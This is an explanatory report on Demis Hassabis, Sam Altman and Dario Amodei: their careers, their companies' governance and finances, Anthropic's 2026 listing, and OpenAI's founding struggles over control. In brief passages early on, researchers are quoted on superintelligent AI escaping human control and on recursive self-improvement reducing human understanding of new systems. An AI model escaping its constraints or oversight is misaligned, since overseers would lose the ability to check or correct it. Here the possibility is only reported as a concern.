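# The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: their backgrounds, their stated priorities and their power over AI

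## Who heads the three companies, and what are they trying to build?

Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their companies train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems: Gemini, the models behind ChatGPT, and Claude. All three men expect such systems to match and then exceed people at most mental work, and have warned that the outcome could be catastrophic. Pillay recalls in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* that in May 2023 they signed a statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who study the industry disagree about how much influence the three have over who controls the technology, compared with competitors, investors and governments.

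Commentators usually discuss the three men together because each leads a lab at the front of the field, warns about the technology he is building and, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, published a plan to regulate it within the same five weeks of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also train large models, but both men draw their power from older businesses and matter here mainly as rivals of the other three.

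Hassabis runs Google DeepMind from London and answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet. The lab builds Gemini, the family of models used in Google's search engine and other products. It also does scientific research, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) describes him as a scientist who expected researchers and world leaders to govern the development of AI and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems. The piece condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, so its portraits of all three men are secondhand and rest on one reporter's reading of their characters.

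Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in late 2022. VandeHei says he has a talent for selling anyone on anything and an unshakable belief in scaling, the idea that more computing power and data will keep producing better models. Many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

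Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells its Claude models mostly to businesses. He used to give new employees a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American bomb project and then fought to restrain the weapon's use. VandeHei infers from this that Amodei believes he must build AI before more reckless people do.

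### What they are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the range of mental tasks people can do. AlphaFold is not general, since it predicts protein structures but cannot draft a contract. In 2025, Altman and Musk expected to have systems within four years that, in Pillay's description, would do "any job that can be done with just a laptop" about as well as a person, or better. This is a rough test for AGI, but it leaves open whether the system must equal an average worker or a leading expert, and whether it must make discoveries of its own. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each set a different threshold, which affects their forecasts.

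Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Musk has distinguished between a system smarter than the smartest human and one smarter than all humans combined. Researchers worry that people may be unable to check or restrain a system that outthinks them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Pillay that loss of control is the default outcome of building such machines. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, found it odd that some leaders expect AI to be smart enough to solve the world's problems but not to escape its constraints.

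A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model may stop being a frontier model within a year of its release, even though its abilities and any dangers that come with them stay the same. The three chief executives' proposals for regulation apply to this small class of models and not to most AI products.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, run an experiment and interpret the result. A model that can do some of these steps speeds up the work on its successor, which can then take on more of them. If this goes far enough, progress no longer depends on how many good researchers a company can hire, and fewer people understand each new system. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the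 prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares, concludes that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz is a commentator with strong views on AI risk, and the summary is his own. But a company is legally liable for misstatements in its prospectus, so the document is better evidence of its intentions than an interview. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, stood outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on self-improving systems.

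### The other founders

Each of the three men started his company with others. Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg, who had researched the theory of machine intelligence, stayed on at the lab. Suleyman later left Google and took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business in 2024.

Altman's co-founders at OpenAI included Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk. Brockman is now OpenAI's president. Sutskever was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and started the company Safe Superintelligence. Musk supplied much of the early money, left the board in 2018 and set up xAI in 2023.

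Anthropic has seven co-founders, all former OpenAI employees: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Daniela Amodei is the company's president and chairs its board. Each co-founder was worth over $20 billion after the company's listing, and all seven have pledged 80% of their personal stakes to charity, according to *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. Together, the co-founders direct just over half of the votes on important corporate matters.

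### What a lab does, and what reaches the chief executive

Each of the three companies is a lab, meaning that it trains, tests and releases frontier models. To train a model, engineers use many thousands of specialised chips to run a very large mathematical function over huge quantities of text, code and images, adjusting the function's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Further training rewards the model for following instructions and completing tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. The labs test what the model can do and how reliably it behaves, including whether it would help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. Each lab publishes a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards it requires for more dangerous models. A lab may release a model as a public chatbot, as a metered service that other firms build into their software, or only to a few chosen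 customers.

Staff make most of the decisions in this work, but four reach the chief executive: how much computing power to buy, when to release a model, when to stop or delay, and whom to sell to.

Computing power is the most expensive of these. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It must reserve much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. It has promised far more for future years, though published estimates differ. NDTV's *As Anthropic Files For IPO, A Look At Its Mounting Losses, Debt* gives more than $500 billion over a decade with six partners; a New York Times tally, cited by The Indian Express, gives as much as $807 billion; and the Wall Street Journal gives about $900 billion.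 Part of the gap comes from agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. Many of the commitments in even the lowest estimate are ones Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. A chief executive who approves such contracts therefore limits his own and any successor's later choices about slowing down.

Competitors put steady pressure on the companies to release models sooner. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told Pillay of multiple instances in which AI teams had to cut corners to launch before a rival. Governments can slow releases. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026 officials in Washington twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

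Stopping is the decision that most clearly hurts the company making it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to give in to business or political pressure, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz finds a narrower commitment in the prospectus, where Anthropic says it will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but treats a general slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. The promise is compatible with the prospectus if Amodei meant delaying particular models, but hard to reconcile with it if he meant slowing the overall pace.

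A company's choice of customers can bring it into conflict with its own government. Moran (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use. The choice of customers also shapes what a lab works on. According to Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, OpenAI once made only 30% of its sales to businesses and now makes most of them to businesses, after a difficult half-year in which Anthropic led the market for AI that writes software.

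Outsiders rarely learn whether a chief executive made a given decision himself or merely approved it, but the men describe the burden as personal. Amodei said in 2025 that "almost every decision I make is balanced on the edge of a knife", and Hassabis said that the people leading the technology probably carried too much responsibility. Hassabis has less responsibility for money than the other two, because Alphabet controls his budget.

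### The companies in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. Delaware law, which governs both, requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's 2021 charter named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; the software developer Willison (2026) found that later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit.

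The law does not fix how much weight directors must give each interest. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance between interests, and a member of the public who feels endangered by a model cannot. This legal form gives directors strong protection if they put safety ahead of profit, but does much less to compel them to do so.

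Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $93.5 billion, including the sale of extra shares to its underwriters, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Reports of its value vary because they count different shares. At the first day's close, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The price fell about 10% the next day.

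OpenAI had not listed its shares as of 1 December 2026. It filed for an IPO in June and hoped to complete it within the year. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman abandoned that timetable in September, citing safety and alignment work. OpenAI is now working towards the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian account of Financial Times reporting. The same account says OpenAI has struggled to raise money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Altman may well have meant the reason he gave, but a weak market would also have been a reason to wait, so the delay reveals little about his priorities.

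| Company | Founded | Legal form | Owner or listing | Latest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; Google bought it in 2014 | Division of Google | Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet does not report the lab's revenue separately; the whole group's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | PBC beneath a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation | Unlisted; aims to list in the first half of 2027 | 1.2 billion weekly users and forecast 2026 revenue of $35 billion, per Exame on 1 December 2026 |
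| Anthropic | 2021 | PBC | Nasdaq, ticker ANT, since 19 November 2026 | Revenue of $33.2 billion for January to September 2026, per Moran; market value of about $1.2 trillion on 20 November, per The Korea Times |

Anthropic thus took in nearly as much in nine months as OpenAI expects for the full year, with far fewer users. Higher figures for OpenAI often refer to annualised revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent short period to twelve months and is well above actual receipts in a fast-growing company. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, compared with a loss of $567 million at Anthropic.

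The three companies are rivals, but Hassabis's employer, Google, is also an investor in Amodei's company, Anthropic, and one of its main suppliers. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and is among its largest shareholders, while Anthropic has agreed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud computing, according to NDTV.

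## How did Demis Hassabis come to lead Google DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it for almost sixteen years, but he is no longer its chief executive. On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced to staff that he was becoming the lab's chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, now runs it day to day. By then Hassabis had worked under Google for twelve years and had spent about six of them trying to win legal independence from it.

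### Chess, computer games and the study of memory

Hassabis grew up in London and started playing chess at four, according to a profile by the private bank LGT. He spent his first chess winnings on a ZX Spectrum, an early home computer, and taught himself to program from the age of eight. In 1988 he wrote a program for his Amiga that played the board game Othello. It beat his younger brother, he recalls in Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. At 13 he reached master standard at chess and was the second-highest-rated player in the world under 14, according to Giacaglia's *DeepMind* (2022). The chess ratings are on record, but the stories about computers rest largely on Hassabis's own memory.

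Hassabis finished school early and had to wait a year before university, so he worked in the games industry. He co-designed and programmed *Theme Park*, which came out in 1994. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he founded a studio, Elixir. Its first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, tried to simulate the politics of an entire invented country and came out years late to mixed reviews. A simpler, comic game about a spy-film villain sold better. He closed the studio in 2005.

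He then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he studied memory and imagination. Hassabis and his colleagues asked patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories, to imagine and describe scenes such as lying on a beach. The patients tended to give scattered details that did not fit together into one place. The result, published in 2007, suggested that the brain reconstructs memories rather than replaying them like recordings, and that it uses some of the same processes to imagine scenes. This was relevant to AI because a machine that could simulate situations it had never encountered could test a plan before acting on it.

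### The founding plan

Hassabis met Shane Legg at the university's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in November 2010, according to the Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis had pitched the idea to Suleyman over a game of poker.

Hassabis still describes the plan in two steps, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026): "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." By solving intelligence he meant building a program that could learn to do almost anything, instead of writing a separate program for each task. He would then use it on scientific problems, starting with physics. Few people in 2010 thought the first step was feasible. Hassabis himself said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024)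 that AI had obviously been "the biggest thing" for decades, but that he had not known whether anyone could build it in his lifetime.

Under this plan, DeepMind would have nothing to sell for years, so it needed patient investors. Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn all invested.

DeepMind began with games. A program can play thousands of games in the time a person plays one, at little cost, and the score shows whether it is improving. In an interview at Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Hassabis called games the perfect proving ground for algorithms. In 2013 his researchers published a program that learned seven Atari video games from only the screen image and the score. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions more or less at random and then favours those that led to higher scores. It outplayed a human expert on three of the seven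 games. The obvious objection to relying on games is that most of the problems Hassabis wanted to solve have no fixed rules or score.

### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Newspapers at the time put the price at about £400 million. Later accounts usually give $650 million, roughly the same sum at that month's exchange rate. Facebook had also tried to buy the company. By later accounts, it offered the founders more money but would not accept the safety conditions they wanted.

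Hassabis said in later interviews that Google accepted two conditions: that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and that Google would set up an ethics board to oversee the use of AI. Neither company published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how binding the terms were or who could enforce them. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

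The case for selling was mostly financial. DeepMind had no revenue, its researchers were expensive, and their experiments needed more and more computing power. Google could pay for all of this without asking for a product soon. In return, the founders gave up ownership, and with it any sure way to hold Google to the conditions of the sale.

### The safety board and the attempt to leave

The ethics board, which DeepMind's founders thought of as a safety board, met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk hosted Google's leaders, the DeepMind founders and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The meeting went badly. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk quotes Musk's chief of staff at the time, who came away believing that Google did not intend to accept any limit on its power. This source was hostile to Google, since Musk soon became a competitor: in December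 he helped to found OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to DeepMind. But the board does not appear to have met again.

The board was poorly designed, even apart from the quarrel. It gave oversight of confidential research to people who might fund or start a rival, and no public evidence suggests that it could have forced Google to do anything.

The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal structure. In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganise itself under a holding company, Alphabet, with its more speculative businesses as separate subsidiaries. One option was for DeepMind to become one of them. That would have given it distance from Google's products, but Alphabet would still have owned it.

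Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had sought a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. They considered a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders but has members who promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. Charities often use this form because nobody can buy the organisation or draw its profits. DeepMind's leaders were confident enough to tell staff about the planned separation from Google at a retreat in Scotland in 2017, where they said the lab would become a "global interest company".

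Google would not give up control, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. Olson reported that mostly senior Google executives would oversee the lab's ethics. The founders had asked for almost the opposite in 2014, when they wanted outsiders to have a say.

DeepMind's accounts help to explain the outcome. The lab lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt that year. Hassabis was asking Google to keep paying for research it would no longer own. He and his best researchers could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave behind the computers and their existing work. Independence might also have changed less than the founders hoped, because a separate DeepMind would still have needed billions for computing power, and whoever supplied the money would have wanted something in return.

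VandeHei writes that the sale to Google "suffocated" Hassabis. The six years of talks make it easy to believe that he found Google's control confining. But he stayed, and during those years he did the work that made him famous.

### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

In March 2016 a DeepMind program called AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, over five games in Seoul. AlphaGo won the first two games (Fortune, 2016) and went on to win the match 4–1. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. AlphaGo instead used two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One was trained on human games and then by playing against itself, and it suggested a few promising moves. The other estimated who was winning from a given position. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead only along promising lines of play.

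Hassabis wrote in a March 2026 retrospective that the match had shown that learning and search could work on scientific problems, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He became known for work on one such problem, protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because parts of the chain that tend to change together in evolution often touch when it folds. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly all known proteins. Hassabis shared his 2024 Nobel Prize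 with his colleague John Jumper and with David Baker, an American biochemist.

AlphaFold gives only partial support to DeepMind's founding plan, which was to build general intelligence first and then apply it to science, because specialists designed AlphaFold for one problem and built in a good deal of biological knowledge. Its effect on medicine is also still uncertain. Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to design drugs. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but its candidate drugs still have to go through clinical trials to show that they are safe and effective.

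The Nobel Prize gave Hassabis a scientific reputation that neither Altman nor Amodei can match, and it must have helped him with governments and recruits. But it did not give him more control over the lab. He had gained that in 2023, when Google responded to OpenAI's ChatGPT by merging DeepMind with Google Brain and putting him in charge.

### Language models and the merger with Google Brain

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's executives feared for the company's search business and declared what Nolan describes as a "code red". Google then had two leading AI labs that competed for staff and computing power. DeepMind, in London, was known for its work on games and proteins, while Google Brain, in California, had done more on language. Researchers at Google Brain had helped to invent the transformer, the design that underlies ChatGPT and its rivals.

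In April 2023 Pichai merged the two labs into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. One reason for the merger, according to Fortune (2026), was the need to pool computing power. Training a frontier model took too much of it for Google to split sensibly between two teams. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai later described the merger as one of several changes meant to simplify the company's structure and speed up its work. In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into Hassabis's lab, according to its post *The AI opportunity*. This extended his authority from the model to the chatbot that most people used to reach it.

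This gave him much more power than he had held before, though of a different kind from what he had sought. In 2017 he was planning to take his research lab out of Google. By 2023 he was running the part of Google that its main products would depend on, which he compared to a nuclear power plant plugged into the rest of the company. That dependence would make the lab far harder to separate from Google.

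VandeHei writes that Hassabis "got LLMs wrong", referring to the large language models behind chatbots, and was deeply sceptical of scaling laws, which predict how far a language model's errors will fall as developers scale it up. OpenAI bet heavily on these laws, while DeepMind spread its effort over many approaches.

Hassabis has replied that scientific labs had systems with similar abilities before OpenAI turned the technology into a product, according to an interview reported in *Google's Hassabis* (Crouse, 2025). This is true, if incomplete. DeepMind was already working on scaling. It had built several large language models by 2022, and in March of that year its researchers published an influential study, known as Chinchilla, of how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text.

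*The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, contains a more candid answer. Mallaby, a journalist, spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. In the book, a speaker who appears to be Hassabis says he would have expected a model trained on fourteen trillion words to turn out "pathetic". Because it did not, he calls language models "unreasonably effective". If the words are his, he is admitting that he did not expect these systems to go as far as they did, even though his lab knew how to build them, and so he had less reason to hurry one to the public. He also had scruples about releasing unfinished technology, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay came from caution and how much from a wrong forecast.

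### The end of his time as chief executive

For a while the merger seemed to have worked. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Then Google fell behind again. It unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but had not done so by early August. An engineer at the lab told Nolan that the trouble had started the previous summer, when Google was defending its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on models that could write software. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left the lab for OpenAI, and Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic.

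In the August announcement, Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president of Google, reporting to Pichai, and nobody took over the title of chief executive. Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist and kept his post at Isomorphic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest.

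Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", and Google called his new role an expanded one. But three engineers told Nolan that they saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One of them said that Google had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. One engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the office where the Gemini team worked, and a former employee called him "known but not seen". Google denied that power was moving and said that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

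Nolan spoke to only four current and former employees, all anonymous, at a low moment for the lab, so their view of Hassabis as a manager may not be typical. Their reading of the reorganisation is better supported, because the new reporting line is public. A Google vice president now runs the lab, and Hassabis, who once tried to separate it from Google, has given up its daily management. He may still have considerable influence over research and long-term strategy, but that depends on Pichai and Kavukcuoglu listening to him.

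Google's position has improved since. By late November it had released four new Gemini models that compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Kavukcuoglu says that being at the frontier is "priority zero". It is too early to give the change of leader much credit for the improvement, because Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped back, and in July Alphabet had raised its planned spending for the year on AI infrastructure and related projects to about $205 billion.

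## How did Sam Altman come to lead OpenAI?

Sam Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in March 2019, more than three years after he helped to found it. He had proposed the organisation to Elon Musk in 2015 so that Google, which owned DeepMind, would not be the first to build AGI. Altman had built his career in start-ups and investment, and never worked as an AI researcher. In 2017 he and Musk both wanted to be chief executive, and two of their co-founders wrote to them expressing doubts about each man's motives.

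### Loopt and Y Combinator

Altman grew up in St Louis and studied computer science at Stanford. He dropped out in 2005, after two years, to work on Loopt, a mobile phone service that showed people where their friends were. That summer Loopt joined the first group of companies at Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups a little money and a few months of advice in return for shares. Loopt raised more than $30 million but never attracted many users, and in 2012 Altman sold it to Green Dot, a payment card company, for about $43 million.

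Loopt's modest result did little harm to Altman's reputation with investors. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, wrote in 2008 that if you dropped Altman on an island full of cannibals, he would be king within five years. But the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that senior employees at Loopt had twice urged its board to fire him for what they called deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The board kept him, and Loopt's investors continued to back him in later ventures. The story appeared a month after OpenAI's board had dismissed him, when reporters were looking for earlier signs of trouble.

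Graham chose Altman to succeed him as president of Y Combinator in 2014, when Altman was 28. Altman admitted more companies, raised a $700 million fund to invest in the more mature ones and set up a non-profit research arm. The job put him in regular contact with wealthy donors and good engineers, and he needed both to start OpenAI.

### The founding of OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years comes from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that became public through Musk's lawsuit or that OpenAI published in its own defence. The messages are genuine, but each side chose many of them to support its case.

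On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers could earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

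A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. He also said that whoever ran the research team probably should not sit on the governing board. Musk agreed to all of it. The plan would have kept AGI out of Google's hands by giving five rich men the final say over it, but the founders never set up the panel. They also dropped the separation between running the lab and overseeing it, and by 2019 Altman was doing both.

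In November, Altman described a non-profit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably work better. Altman and the others kept the non-profit structure, which helped them recruit. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that researchers elsewhere would trust. In a draft of the launch announcement, Altman wrote that the lab would have no financial obligations and that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

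Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI's figures in Fortune (2024). Reports of the later trial put Musk's share at $38 million.

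DeepMind worried both Altman and Musk. On the day OpenAI launched, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". It was reasonable to worry about one company controlling AGI, but the emails contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted that kind of power, and in those same years he was trying to free his lab from Google's control.

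The founders also promised openness but kept their reservations mostly private. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", so the public has better grounds than he does for complaining that OpenAI later became secretive.

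### The contest for control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for their plans. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a complex video game, and needed far more computing power than it had expected. Sutskever explained to Musk that engineers had recently learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips at once. Before then, a rich company could run more experiments than a university but not much larger ones. Now the lab with the most hardware could try things that nobody else could. OpenAI had 600 of these specialised chips, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI, which is far less than the value of the computing contracts Anthropic has since signed.

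Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit company. In August its program beat top professionals at one-on-one Dota 2, which Musk called "the triggering event", and they began to negotiate terms. OpenAI (2024) maintains that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI published this partisan account while Musk was suing it, but his own emails support much of it. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly, because the four directors he appointed would have only a quarter of the votes once the board grew to perhaps sixteen people. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

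On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever and Brockman thought his conduct in the talks suggested otherwise, and they feared he would not give it up when the time came. Musk had argued that the others could protect themselves by leaving, but Sutskever replied that a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual who left. He added that the founders had started OpenAI partly to prevent Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

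This reasoning does not depend on Musk's character, so it applies equally to anyone else who might hold the same power. The letter also criticised Altman. Sutskever and Brockman praised him for standing up to Musk when they had been ready to ignore the question of control, and said his answers to hard problems had turned out to be "deep and correct". But they had not been able to trust his judgement fully. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. A former mayor of San Francisco had written that spring that Altman was thinking of running for governor of California.

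According to *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company by the journalist Karen Hao, Brockman and Sutskever at first preferred Musk as chief executive. Altman then asked Brockman, a friend, whether it would be dangerous to put someone so erratic in charge, and Brockman persuaded Sutskever to back Altman instead. If Hao is right, Altman's warnings about Musk's power also helped his own candidacy, though he may well have believed them.

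Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found them childish at times and wanted ten days away to think.

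The dispute resumed because OpenAI still had no way to pay for the hardware. In January 2018 its leaders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. Members of the safety team objected, and Musk said it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, then suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's revenue to fund its work. Musk forwarded the suggestion, commenting that only Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

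Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that he was avoiding a future conflict of interest with Tesla, which was developing its own AI. The conflict was real, but the announcement didn't mention the struggle that came before his departure.

### The capped-profit company

After Musk left, Altman took charge of raising money. Zilis told Musk in March 2018 that four or five large companies were interested in investing, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. In a charter published the following month, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

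OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. The non-profit's board controlled it, and investors and employees signed agreements that put the charter ahead of their financial returns. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. The cap for the first round was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

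The cap was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Until then, investors had the same reason as any shareholder to want faster growth. In the design's defence, the founders were planning for that level of success. If AGI produced almost unlimited wealth, most of it would go to the non-profit, and in the meantime investors had a reason to fund the research.

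OpenAI said it could not raise enough money as a non-profit. In September 2017 Altman expected donations to bring in tens of millions of dollars, while Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. Altman told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI dropped it. Even that would have been far less than the founders thought they needed. In December 2018 Musk told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

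Altman told Musk of his appointment in a short email with a draft of the announcement: "We made Greg chairman and me CEO of the new entity." Eighteen months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had asked Altman why he wanted the CEO title so much. By then OpenAI depended on him to bring in investors, and that probably outweighed their doubts.

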